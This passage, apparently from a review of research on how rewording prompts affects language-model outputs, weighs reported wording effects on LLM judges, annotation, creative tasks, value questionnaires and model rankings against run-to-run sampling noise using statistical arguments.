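The judge may still be sensitive to wording. For a yes-or-no verdict, the expected drop is again (p − q)², the squared change in the probability of "yes", so a moderate change in probability produces only a small drop. The 95% interval for this judge includes drops of up to 6.2 points, which rewording could cause by moving 25 points of probability from one rating to another on every summary.

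The drop also depends on the decoding method. If a new instruction lowers the probability of "yes" from 55% to 45%, the item contributes the maximum of 1 under greedy decoding, but only 0.1², or 0.01, if the judge samples its verdict.

*JudgeSense* found a reduction of this kind when it ran Haiku through an agent harness, which is software that manages a model's calls. This harness offered no control over temperature. On factuality, agreement fell to 91.0% on repetition and 90.0% after rewording, and the gap between them narrowed from 4.4 points to 1.0. On coherence, the gap narrowed from 20.6 points to 12.4. The harness also sent the items in batches of fifty, so noise may not be the only reason the gaps narrowed.

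Because of this problem, the study draws no conclusions from the 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task where agreement on repetition is below 90%. This rule affects the results because agreement on repetition is part of the measure. It raises the average drop for coherence from 15.8 to 18.1 points but changes the other three averages by half a point or less.

Scoring errors can also lower agreement between repeated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's repeated answers matched on only 78.9% of the relevance items. The software could not read 33% of the model's replies to one of the two instructions and 12% of its replies to the other, and it counted unreadable replies as disagreements. Sonnet's 15.8-point drop is therefore weak evidence of a wording effect.

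### Related judges are not independent evidence

The average drop was positive on all four tasks:

| Task | Verdict | Judges (developers) | Average drop | Standard error, by developer | Clearly above 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 (6) | 18.1 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 (8) | 5.7 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 (7) | 4.5 | 1.2 | No |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 (8) | 3.4 | 1.0 | No |

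Any difference between the probabilities that the two instructions lead to makes (p − q)² positive, so with enough items, almost any rewording would pass a test for an average drop above zero. *JudgeSense* therefore tests whether the average drop exceeds 2 points, which it treats as the smallest difference that matters in practice. Its researchers chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

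All four tasks pass the test if each judge counts as independent evidence. But the 25 judges come from eight developers, and Alibaba made seven of them. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so they may also share a sensitivity to particular words. Grouping the judges by developer makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and preference and relevance then fail.

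Preference comes close, with an average drop 2.5 points above the threshold. That is about two standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.042 with seven developers. The paper describes its p-values as corrected for testing four tasks, but this one matches an uncorrected calculation. Correcting it gives about 0.083, so the verdict in the table is still right.

The failed tests concern judges in general. For the 25 judges in the study, a separate analysis that resampled the source documents and questions behind the items gave 95% intervals of 4.0 to 6.6 points for preference and 3.0 to 4.6 points for relevance, both above the threshold. Rewording therefore had a real average effect on these models in all four tasks. It is uncertain whether the effect on preference and relevance would be as large in models from other developers, including OpenAI, which has no model in the study.

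The large drop for coherence comes partly from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ratings to switch between. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average drop shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. That is still larger than the drop for factuality, though a different cutoff would give a different figure.

The comparison also depends on whether the paired instructions call for the same verdict. No independent person or model checked the forty pairs for the current version. The wordings look equivalent, and the differences between judges are some evidence that they are. An earlier version, since withdrawn, included an instruction that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", and that instruction produced nearly the same flip rate in every judge. In the current version, the drops for factuality range from about 1 to 14 points across judges, which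 a defect shared by all the judges would not readily explain.

Repeating each prompt once cannot show which verdict a judge usually gives. *JudgeSense* describes Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated each evaluation fifty times with two judges from one provider. Switching between equivalent instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. Fifty runs remove most of the noise from the majority verdict, except on items where the judge is almost evenly split.

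### A judge of research questions in astronomy

A second study of judges found a gap almost as large as the one for coherence. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether research questions generated from older astronomy papers anticipated later work. GPT-4.1 compared each question with eight abstracts from the later literature and classified it as answered, partly addressed, posed but not resolved, or ignored.

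Mao ran the judge again on 90 questions at temperature zero. Two reruns with the same instructions matched the original verdicts on 96.7% and 93.3% of questions. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.95 and 0.91. κ fell to 0.68 with a rewrite of the instructions that Mao describes as semantically equivalent.

Based on the figures for the reruns, a κ of 0.68 corresponds to about 20 changed verdicts out of 90, compared with 3 and 6 in the reruns themselves. Even with only 90 questions, sampling error would rarely produce a gap that large.

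Mao ran the rewritten prompt only once, and its verdicts might vary more between runs than the original's. The size of the wording effect is therefore uncertain. The wording did have an effect, because if both prompts gave the same probabilities for every verdict, a run of one would disagree with a run of the other no more often than two runs of the original would. The result comes from a single rewrite, and another might have changed many more verdicts or far fewer.

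The verdict categories also leave a lot to interpretation. Two human annotators who labelled the same 90 questions agreed at a κ of only 0.17. If careful readers cannot agree on what counts as "partially addressed", a small change in the instructions may easily change which questions the judge puts in that category. Mao also tested replacing the category names with neutral codes while keeping their definitions. κ fell further, to 0.57, and the judge never used the code for questions that the literature had posed but not resolved. The names had evidently influenced the verdicts, although removing them takes away information as well as changing the wording.

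### Targeted edits and ordinary paraphrases

*Compared to What?* uses repetition for a different purpose, to test whether a model reacts to one feature of a prompt, such as a patient's gender. The experiment used two Llama 3.1 models and 100 medical cases, each with three yes-or-no questions about what the patient should do. The researchers changed the patient's gender, removed all mention of it, added expressions of uncertainty or added colourful language. The four edits, three questions and two models make 24 combinations.

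The repeat control measures sampling noise. Each model answered every original and edited prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For each case, the researchers measured how far the proportions of "yes" and "no" differed between the two prompts. They then pooled the 20 answers and made 10,000 random splits into two groups of ten, measuring the difference for each split. An edit exceeds the noise if its average effect is larger than nearly all of these random differences.

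Fourteen of the 24 combinations did so, including every test of uncertain or colourful language and two of the six tests of changed gender.

The other baseline measures how much an ordinary paraphrase changes the model's answer. GPT-5.2 reworded each case with no intended change in meaning and a target of altering the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. Of the 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise, 12 were not significantly larger than the effect of this paraphrase. The two that were larger both came from colourful language, on two questions with the smaller model.

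This result suggests that paraphrasing also changes answers by more than sampling noise. If an edit's effect exceeds noise and a paraphrase's effect is about as large, the paraphrase's effect probably exceeds noise too. But the researchers did not run the repeat test on the paraphrases. With only 100 cases, a paraphrase's effect could also be considerably smaller than the edit's without the difference being statistically significant.

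When the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the smaller model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. This is some further evidence of prompt sensitivity, because sampling noise would not normally increase with the size of an edit. However, each rise is only about two standard errors, and both come from the same 100 cases.

Larger paraphrases may also change the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a patient mentions an ache in the arms after sneezing. A long paraphrase adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which is new medical information. Part of the effect of the largest paraphrases may therefore come from their content.

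The clearest evidence about paraphrase comes from another experiment in *Compared to What?*, on bias in decisions about pain treatment. The researchers read the probability of refusing treatment directly from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, so sampling could not affect the results. They compared original and paraphrased versions of 50 cases in 28 tests. All 28 differences were significant at the 5% level, and 18 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The tests overlap because they cover only eight groups of patients, but they show a wording effect in this old model.

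A better-known figure from the same paper is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when the patient's gender was changed, and to 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased. This is good evidence that gender has no special effect, but it doesn't show that paraphrasing has an effect, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers and might change a similar share of its answers if given the same questions unchanged.

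The medical cases also show how noise can hide an effect. Changing the patient's gender had nearly the same measured effect on both Llama models' answers about whether the patient could manage at home. The effect was significant only for the larger model, whose answers varied less than half as much when the same prompt was repeated.

### Lists of recommended products

Longer and more open-ended answers vary much more between runs. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend products and services with web search on. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of brands recommended in both, divided by the number recommended in either.

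The brands named in two runs of the same prompt had an average overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. After what the researchers call cosmetic rewording, the overlap was 0.288, with a 95% interval from 0.215 to 0.361. If every answer named ten brands, two runs of the same prompt would share about seven, and runs of two different wordings would share between four and five.

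Some of these rewordings ask for different things. Replacing "best CRM" with "top CRM" (CRM is software for managing customer relationships) preserves the request, but the cosmetic group also treats "what are the best CRMs?", "recommend a CRM" and "compare top CRMs" as equivalent. The first asks for several products and the second for one. If a model lists five brands in reply to the first and only the highest-ranked of those five in reply to the second, the overlap is 0.2 even though the ranking has not changed. The paper gives no separate figure for synonyms, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from wording alone.

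A second group of rewordings added requirements, such as a country or a type of company, and lowered the overlap to 0.135. This drop is not evidence of a wording effect, because a buyer in Germany may need different software from a buyer in Britain.

The two baselines also come from different prompts. Jack and colleagues measured repetition on 50 prompts, with 30 runs of each per setting, and rewording on variants of about 20 others. If the second set covered markets with more competing brands, its overlap would be lower even without rewording. But this would explain the whole gap only if repeating those prompts gave an overlap as low as about 0.29. The researchers could check this without new runs by comparing the 20 runs of each reworded prompt per setting with one another.

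Web search adds another way for wording to affect the answer. A new phrase may bring up different pages, and the model can then recommend different brands even if it reads every page in the same way. The effect comes from the whole system and may be weak evidence about a model that answers from memory. Raising reasoning effort from low to high did not help, changing the overlap between wordings by at most 0.05.

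### Scores for the same robot behaviour

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested models that use a recording of a robot to score its progress towards a goal from 1 to 5. Developers can use such scores to train robots. They kept the recording the same and reworded the goal, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Their main measure is how often the same recording gets both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different wordings.

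With synonyms, this happened on 34% of recordings for GPT-4o, 15% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rewriting goals from actions into end states, or the reverse, gave 38%, 30% and 16%. The paraphrases seem mostly sound. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 210 and objected to only one of the 169 that had passed the automatic check of meaning.

The main results do not compare these shares with reruns of an unchanged goal, and this kind of measure is very sensitive to noise. Each recording has about nine paraphrases on average. If every score had a 5% chance of landing on the opposite side, nine runs of a single wording would produce a contradiction 37% of the time.

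The samples also seem to be smaller than the benchmark's 2,390 recordings. Every published share is a multiple of 1/118 for synonyms, 1/167 for changes in sentence structure, and 1/140 for changes between action and end state, so the results probably come from 425 recordings in total. GPT-5.1's rise from 15% to 30% is still unlikely to be chance, but the two figures come from different recordings, which may not be equally hard to score.

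Jeung and colleagues calculated the share of contradictions for different numbers of paraphrases. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, the share was 14% with three paraphrases and 21% with both seven and fifteen. If the differences came only from independent noise, Wang's U-shaped distribution would give about 14%, 22% and 28% for a model that gives passing scores 10% of the time. The levelling off at 21% suggests that only some recordings are sensitive to wording, but it could also mean that few recordings had more than seven paraphrases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share kept rising, from 13% to 26% to 29%, much as expected from noise.

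### Type of task, length of answer and factual questions

Three of the studies give comparable figures for repetition and rewording:

| Study | Task | Form of the answer | Repetition | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JudgeSense* | Is a statement true? | Yes or no | 96.8% agreement | 91.1% agreement |
| *JudgeSense* | How coherent is a summary? | A number from 1 to 5 | 96.0% agreement | 77.9% agreement |
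| Mao | Did later papers answer a question? | One of four categories | 93–97% agreement | About 78% agreement |
| Jack and colleagues | Which products are best? | List of brands after a web search | 0.50–0.61 overlap | 0.288 overlap |

When the same prompt is repeated, agreement is high for short verdicts and much lower for lists of products, consistent with longer answers generally varying more. The additional effect of rewording does not depend on length in the same way. A factuality verdict and a coherence rating are both a single word or digit, but rewording reduces agreement three times as much for coherence. The effect seems larger where several answers are defensible, as with the quality of a summary or the choice of a product. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their models, rewordings and measures.

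The factuality task comes closest to an ordinary factual question, but the judge checks an existing statement instead of producing the fact itself. *JudgeSense* also reworded only the instruction, so it cannot show the effect of rewording the factual question. Faghih and colleagues did reword the question, but without a repeat control.

Lower agreement also does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. On a true-or-false statement, every changed verdict replaces a right answer with a wrong one or the reverse. Haiku's 11 changed verdicts could therefore raise or lower its accuracy by 0.4 to 4.4 points, depending on how many cancel out. The study's design cannot show which wording is better, because each pair of instructions was tested on different statements.

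## Creative writing, annotation and value questionnaires: dividing the variance

Some studies estimate how much of the total variation comes from rewording the prompt and how much from rerunning it unchanged. They use variances because the variances of independent sources add up to the total. A prompt share of 20% then means a fifth of the variance comes from differences between prompts. Separating this share from run-to-run noise requires several runs of every prompt, which Brittlebench did not have.

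A source's share of the variance also depends on which models and prompts the study includes. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs of the same prompt, and the averages for different prompts also have a standard deviation of 1 point, so each source accounts for half the variance. If the researchers add other models whose averages differ by a standard deviation of 3 points, the total variance rises from 2 to 11 and the prompt's share falls to 9%, although wording affects each model as much as before. If they instead keep one model but choose more varied prompts, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the prompt's share rises to 90%.

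### Uses for a plastic bottle

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, a task from a standard creativity test. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times per model at the provider's default settings, which gave 12,000 responses. An automated scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5. For each response, the researchers averaged these ratings and counted the ideas.

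Five of the ten prompts used strategies that could change the output. For example, one told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Four others made minor changes to the baseline prompt: synonyms, a different output format, a different order of information, and typing errors. The published shares cover all ten prompts, so they don't measure the effect of equivalent wordings.

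The paper's appendix gives the average and standard deviation for every model and prompt, which is enough to estimate the shares for the baseline and the four minor variations alone. The middle column below shows the result:

| Source of variance | Originality, all ten prompts | Originality, baseline and minor variations | Number of ideas, all ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 67% | 51.3% |
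| Prompt | 36.4% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Prompts affecting models differently | 12.1% | 6% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 18% | 33.7% |

Across all ten prompts, the choice of prompt explains more than three times as much of the variance in originality as repeated runs do, but across the minor variations alone it explains about half as much.

Even the 10% may be too high for pure rewording. The prompt with synonyms also asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", and the reordered prompt asks for surprising ones. These two had the highest average originality of the five, 3.63 and 3.59, compared with 3.49 for the baseline. Without them, the prompt's estimated share of the variance is zero. The new output format and the typing errors changed the average by no more than 0.02 points, although some individual models' scores changed more. The new format lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.21 points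 and raised GPT-5.2's by 0.15.

Haase and colleagues conclude that the minor variations performed about as well as the baseline. But the prompt with synonyms scored 0.06 to 0.21 points higher than the baseline in all 12 models. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of these differences is less than 0.02, so the effect is small but real. That prompt's request for less typical ideas may explain it.

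Someone who uses only one model can ignore the differences between models, but the effect of a prompt then includes both its general effect and its particular effect on that model. Together these account for 82% of the remaining variance in originality with all ten prompts, and 47% with only the baseline and minor variations. For a typical model, then, a minor change of prompt matters about as much as running the same prompt again. These figures are for whole responses, which contained 48 ideas on average. Averaging over that many ideas removes much of the chance variation, so the originality of a single idea would vary more between runs.

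The published 95% interval for the prompt share in originality is narrow, from 35.8% to 37.1%. The researchers calculated it by resampling the runs while keeping the same prompts and models, so it reflects how precisely they measured the share for these ten prompts but not how much the share might change with another ten. If the prompts were a random sample from a larger population with normally distributed effects, the interval would run from about 21% to 66%.

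The models listed an average of 58 ideas with the baseline prompt and 20 with the one about the most creative person, but the paper calls the effect of prompts on the number of ideas negligible because their share of the variance is 4.2%. That share is small because the models differ so much. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each averaged more than 150 ideas, and no other model averaged more than 49.

A few models also produced most of the run-to-run variance in the number of ideas. GPT-5.1, which listed an average of 216 ideas with the baseline prompt (standard deviation 132), accounts for about 61% of it. Two versions of Qwen 3 account for most of the rest, and the other nine models together contribute only 7%. The 33.7% share for repeated runs is therefore a poor guide to how much a typical model's list would vary in length.

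### Safety verdicts and political ratings

Haase and colleagues used only one object, so their study cannot show how much results vary between test items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates the variance from items, prompt wordings, judge models, temperatures and repeated runs. In one experiment, three judge models classified 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified every item eight times for each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

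Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 5%. These shares depend on the scale of measurement. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and log-odds stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. When Messing analysed the same data in log-odds, the share for disagreement about particular items rose to 87%.

Another experiment used the same design to measure the political ideology of 150 texts written by language models. The judges either rated a text's conservatism from 1 to 5 or chose between two texts. The last row below is what remains after subtracting the published shares from 100%:

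| Source of variance | Rating from 1 to 5 | Choice between two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Judges being stricter or more lenient overall | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Residual, including repeated runs | 9.1% | 31.4% |
| Everything else, including prompt wording | 4.0% | 5.1% |

Prompt wording therefore explains at most 4% of the variance in ratings and 5% of the variance in choices. The residual is an upper limit on run-to-run noise, because it also includes any effects the statistical model leaves out. For choices between two texts, the residual is six times as large as everything in the last row, so noise probably contributed more than wording. Messing notes that the five wordings were deliberately similar, so more varied instructions would probably have explained more of the variance.

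The two formats also differ in what is judged, since one question is about a single text and the other about a pair. Still, the change in the item share from 72% to 13% shows that a share from one annotation task is a poor predictor of the share in another.

### Single answers and average scores

A wording effect can be a tiny part of the variance in single answers and a large part of the variance in a test score. Suppose researchers ask N questions under V wordings and run each combination R times. The variance of the average score is then

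Var(mean score) = P/V + I/N + C/(N × V) + E/(N × V × R)

P is the variance in overall accuracy between wordings, and I is the variance in difficulty between questions. C is the variance from a wording helping on some questions and hurting on others, and E is run-to-run noise. Adding questions reduces every term except P.

For example, if the overall accuracies of different wordings have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, P is 0.0004. If the other three sources add up to 0.2, P is 0.2% of the variance in single answers. But in a test with 1,000 questions, one wording and one run, the other sources contribute 0.0002 to the variance of the average, and P accounts for two thirds of the total.

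A revised version of Messing's paper reports how much each source contributes to the variance of the average. For AILuminate, prompt wording and repeated runs each account for less than 0.5%. In an MMLU experiment with 200 questions, four wordings and three models, all the terms that involve the prompt together account for 2.7%. An ordinary test uses only one wording, and its share would be larger because the formula divides every prompt term by the number of wordings. The prompt terms would be up to four times as large relative to the other terms, which would raise their share to at most about 10%.

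The MMLU experiment originally had a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Messing excluded this prompt because many of the replies hit the length limit before finishing. Counting those replies as wrong would raise the share of variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%. Most of that 70% would reflect missing answers rather than a lack of knowledge, so a single faulty prompt can account for most of a variance share.

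Ordinary confidence intervals leave out P when a study uses only one wording. Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three judge models assessed each pair under five wordings. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals from a single judge and wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. More data made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around the average for that one judge and wording. The error comes from differences between judges as well as between wordings.

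The paper's results on propaganda are less informative about wording. Three judges assessed which country a text favoured, and Messing compared their verdicts with the majority of nine human raters. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 84% over 45 combinations of prompt, judge and temperature, but there were only 50 texts. If two combinations typically differed in correctness on 17% of the texts, the expected spread would be 18 points even if all combinations were equally accurate overall.

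### Annotation with detailed instructions

Detailed instructions may reduce the effect of wording. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) gave four models the instructions that human annotators had used to classify messages from economics experiments. The models had to identify promises and judge how many steps of strategic reasoning a player had used. Çelebi and Penczynski tested five layouts at temperature zero, with either the full instructions or a one-line version.

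The study did not repeat any prompts, so its results cannot show what share of the variance is run-to-run noise. However, it compared prompts with McNemar's test, a form of the sign test, which guards against mistaking independent noise for a general effect on accuracy. Changing the layout had a significant effect in 2 of 48 comparisons with the full instructions and in 12 of 48 with the one-line version. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than 1 point in all four models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

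With a significance threshold of 0.001, the test would have missed small effects of layout. If one prompt was right and the other wrong on 10% of the messages, their accuracy would need to differ by 2.7 points to reach significance on the largest task (1,494 messages) and by 4.7 points on the smallest (493). The results support the view that full instructions make accuracy less sensitive to layout, but wording could still change many individual labels in both directions.

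### Questionnaires about values and opinions

A questionnaire about values has no correct answers, so researchers judge a model by how consistently it responds. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined a popular political questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements. Models' answers changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, changed the method of forcing a choice, or let the models answer freely. The last two changes alter the task as well as its wording.

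Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reported similar problems in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested five models on measures of cultural alignment, or how closely a model's answers match those of people from a particular culture. They found cases where the results were unstable, where they did not extend to other topics, and where prompts failed to steer a model towards a given culture.

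Attributing such changes to wording again requires a control that repeats the same prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, observe that Khan and colleagues treat instability as a single phenomenon. Khan and colleagues' result therefore shows that the measurements are unreliable, but not how much of the unreliability comes from wording.

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure the two sources separately. They gave 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values, on subjects such as happiness, national pride and the importance of God. To measure run-to-run noise, they ran one prompt with ten random seeds. To measure sensitivity to the prompt, they used 30 variants of the sentence that introduces the question. For each model and question, they then calculated

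noise-to-signal ratio = (SD over seeds + SD over variants) / SD between models

The SD between models measures how much their average answers differ. A ratio above 1 means the combined noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question with usable results (42%).

The 30 variants combine three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent and leave the text of the survey questions unchanged. One variant tells the model that it is "an average human being", another that it is "a world citizen", and some add an instruction to answer decisively. A person might reasonably answer a question about national pride differently as a world citizen, so part of the variation may be a response to the prompt's content.

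The two standard deviations in the numerator also come from different temperature settings. The nine open models ran at 1.0 for the seeds and at zero for the variants. Qwen2.5-3B gave the same answer about the importance of God under all 30 variants, but its answers over ten seeds had a standard deviation of 0.97 on a ten-point scale. Greedy decoding removed the sampling noise from the variants and may also have hidden changes in the answer probabilities, so this result does not show that repetition matters more than wording for this model.

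The three hosted models raise a different problem, because Nguyen and Ahmad give conflicting accounts of the temperature used for the variants. They write in the description of the models that these three ran at their default temperatures throughout, but elsewhere that the variants ran at temperature zero. If the variants ran at the default temperatures, the SD over variants already includes run-to-run noise, and the ratio counts that noise twice. GPT-4o's answers about abortion, for example, had an SD of 1.03 over seeds and 0.98 over variants, which is what one would expect if the variants had no effect, yet the ratio is 1.38. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the SD over seeds is zero on every question because its interface does not let users set a seed, and Nguyen and Ahmad treat the resulting ratios as lower limits.

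For these reasons, the sum of the two figures does not measure total variation. Nguyen and Ahmad add the standard deviations (SDs) as a deliberately conservative upper limit. Even if the settings had matched, independent sources would be combined by adding their variances. The ratio, recalculated this way from their full table of results, exceeds 1 in about 37 combinations instead of 49. The SD over variants alone exceeds the SD between models in about 14 combinations, or 12% of the total.

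The ratio also depends on which models are in the study, because adding one with very different views would increase the SD between models and lower the ratio for all the others. And it describes a single answer, whereas a model's position on the cultural map is an average over ten variants for each tone. If the variation were independent, averaging ten answers would cut its SD by a factor of 3.2. Many models could therefore be distinguishable by their averages even when they aren't by a single answer.

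The most extreme results rest on incomplete data. The highest ratio, 5.56, comes from AceGPT-7B's answers about abortion. This model, trained for Arabic, gave usable answers in only 5 of the 10 repeated runs and to only 9 of the 30 variants. Tone had its largest effect on Mistral-7B, moving it 2.4 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between some countries. It moved Qwen2.5-3B only 0.11 units. But Mistral-7B answered the questions about God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 variants, so part of its movement may come from which variants it answered.

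Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer about the justifiability of homosexuality differed from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other prompt variants. The reference is the answer to a single prompt, so if it happened to be unusual, nearly all the others would differ from it even if they agreed with each other. The standard deviation over all 30 variants, 1.23 on a ten-point scale, better measures how much the answers varied.

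The study also includes one comparison between two wordings of a question. An earlier version asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B often refused to answer the original question, "How important is God in your life?" The median noise-to-signal ratio over the models was 1.45 with the altered wording and fell to 0.95 when the researchers restored the original. They attribute the difference to AceGPT-7B's refusals, which the altered wording had partly concealed. A change in which models answer can thus alter the ratio even if the other models' answers are as consistent as before.

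## Claims that rewording changes which model ranks first

A ranking records only which model is ahead, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 10. If two models score almost the same, very little noise can change their order.

Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 71% and model B 70%, and both answer the same 1,000 questions. On average, only A is right on 13% of them and only B on 12%, so exactly one model is right on 25%. The paired standard error of the difference is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 points. This is larger than the difference itself, so B will score higher on about 26% of tests of this size. If the models take two such tests with different questions, the winner will change 39% of the time, even with the same prompt wording. Detecting the one-point difference four times out of five would take nearly 20,000 questions.

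The order can also change between runs on the same questions. Suppose A scores one point higher than B on average on these 1,000 questions, and both models sample their answers. If each model switches between right and wrong on 21% of questions from one run to the next, as Wang's formula predicts at this accuracy, B will win about a quarter of runs. If the models instead give one-letter answers at temperature zero and the flip rate is 2%, B will win only about 1% of runs.

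### Significant reversals in both directions

The best evidence that formatting can change how models rank comes from Sclar and colleagues. They counted a reversal when one model led by at least 2 points with one format and trailed by at least 2 points with another, a swing of at least 4 points. Given such a lead with one format, the probability of a reversal with another was 0.141 for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In 76% of the first pair's reversals and 47% of the second's, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions.

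The significance tests were one-sided McNemar tests, which ignore every question that both models get right or both get wrong. If exactly one model is right on 250 of the 1,000 questions and the models are equally good, each should answer about half of those 250 correctly. Significance at the 5% level requires a margin of about 26 questions, for example 138 to 112, which is a lead of 2.6 points. Some of the 2-point leads would therefore not be significant.

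Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of leads that reversed with significant results in both directions, which was 10.7% in the first pair (0.141 × 0.76) and 6.6% in the second. If two models were equally accurate with every format, and the errors were independent between formats, the second format would give the other model a significant lead only 5% of the time. The true chance rate is probably lower. All formats used the same questions, so a set that happened to suit one model would tend to favour it repeatedly, and models of unequal ability would generally reverse less often. The result for LLaMA-2-13B and 70B is therefore well above chance, and the result for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B is above it by a smaller margin.

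These figures are averages over pairs of formats, so Sclar and colleagues did not inflate them by picking the most striking pair. A claim that *some* pair of prompts reverses the order would be much weaker. If two models were equally good and their errors were independent, ten formats would include a significant lead in each direction on 15% of tasks, and 100 formats would do so on 99%.

But the pairs overlap. If LLaMA-2-70B won with nine of ten formats and failed badly with the tenth, that one format would account for nine reversals, or 20% of the 45 pairs. A 14% reversal rate is therefore compatible with a stable ranking that an occasional bad format upsets.

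Such a format may distort only the scoring, as may have happened on task280 under probability ranking, the method used for the main figures. Exact prefix matching has its own weakness, because a model sometimes writes something that matches none of the valid answers. Across tasks and formats, the share of replies that matched any valid answer correlated with accuracy at 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and 0.93 to 0.96 for the Falcon models. Under exact prefix matching, a Falcon model's rank depends largely on whether the format gets it to give a valid answer.

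### Brittlebench's 63%

Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each task before and after a single change to the prompt, and the order changed in 63% of cases. Any swap counts, however small the difference between the two models. They report no baseline for the 63%, such as rankings from a rerun of the unchanged prompts or from fresh questions.

The accuracy tables allow a rough estimate of how often sampling noise alone would change the ranking. In the newer version of the tables, the six models average 81.5%, 78.5%, 75.7%, 66.4%, 64.7% and 43.5% without worked examples. Suppose the gaps were the same on every test and each model's correctness flipped on 20% of questions between two runs. Two runs of the same prompts would then rank the models differently about 70% of the time on a test the size of GPQA Diamond (198 questions), 21% of the time on one the size of ARC-Challenge (1,172)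 and almost never on one the size of MMLU (about 14,000). Drawing new questions would have the same effect if every pair of models differed in correctness on 20% of them. If decoding were fully deterministic, rerunning the prompts would change nothing, but drawing new questions could still change the ranking.

The 63% probably doesn't come from these tables, though. It stayed the same when a revision of the paper changed the maximum drop in the abstract from 12% to 21%. The published rank correlations are also consistent with averages over seven tasks, but the accuracy tables cover six. In the newer tables, typos move Qwen3-32B from first place to fourth on average when the prompt includes worked examples, yet the rank correlation for that change is 0.95, one of the highest.

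If the rankings come from the older results, noise could explain more of them. Three of the six models in those results averaged 46.9%, 47.6% and 48.7%. On a 1,000-question test with the same 20% flip rate, two runs of identical prompts would rank these three differently about two thirds of the time. It is unclear how much of the 63% is due to the prompt changes.

The rank correlations say more than the 63% because they reflect how far models move. Spearman's correlation for n models is

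ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the change in a model's place. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.943. Most of the changes to prompts with worked examples have average correlations between 0.90 and 0.97, equivalent to about one such swap per task or two at most. Splitting words has the highest, 0.967. That is so close to 1 that the order can have changed on at most four of the seven tasks, and if it changed on four, each change was a single swap between neighbours.

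Line breaks and quotation marks had larger effects, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 when the prompts contained no examples. One model moving three places on a task would produce a correlation of 0.66. Scoring error is also a serious possibility for these two changes.

In the newer accuracy tables, the six models, ranked by average accuracy without worked examples, keep their order under 9 of the 15 changes to the prompt. Each of the other six changes swaps one pair of neighbours. Four of these swaps, including one under each of the three kinds of paraphrase, are between the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Llama 3.3 leads the other by 1.7 points on the original prompts and by 1.1 to 2.0 points under all six word-level changes, so its original lead was probably not due to chance. Under the paraphrases it trails by 1.0 to 1.5 points. This reversal may well be a real effect of the wording,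 or of how the answers were scored, but the two models are so close that their order hardly matters.

Quotation marks produced one larger reversal when the prompt included worked examples, moving Qwen3-8B from 9 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B to 14 points behind. On tests of this size, neither a rerun nor a fresh draw of questions would cause a swing that large, but a scorer that misread one model's answers could.

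### Rankings on fresh questions

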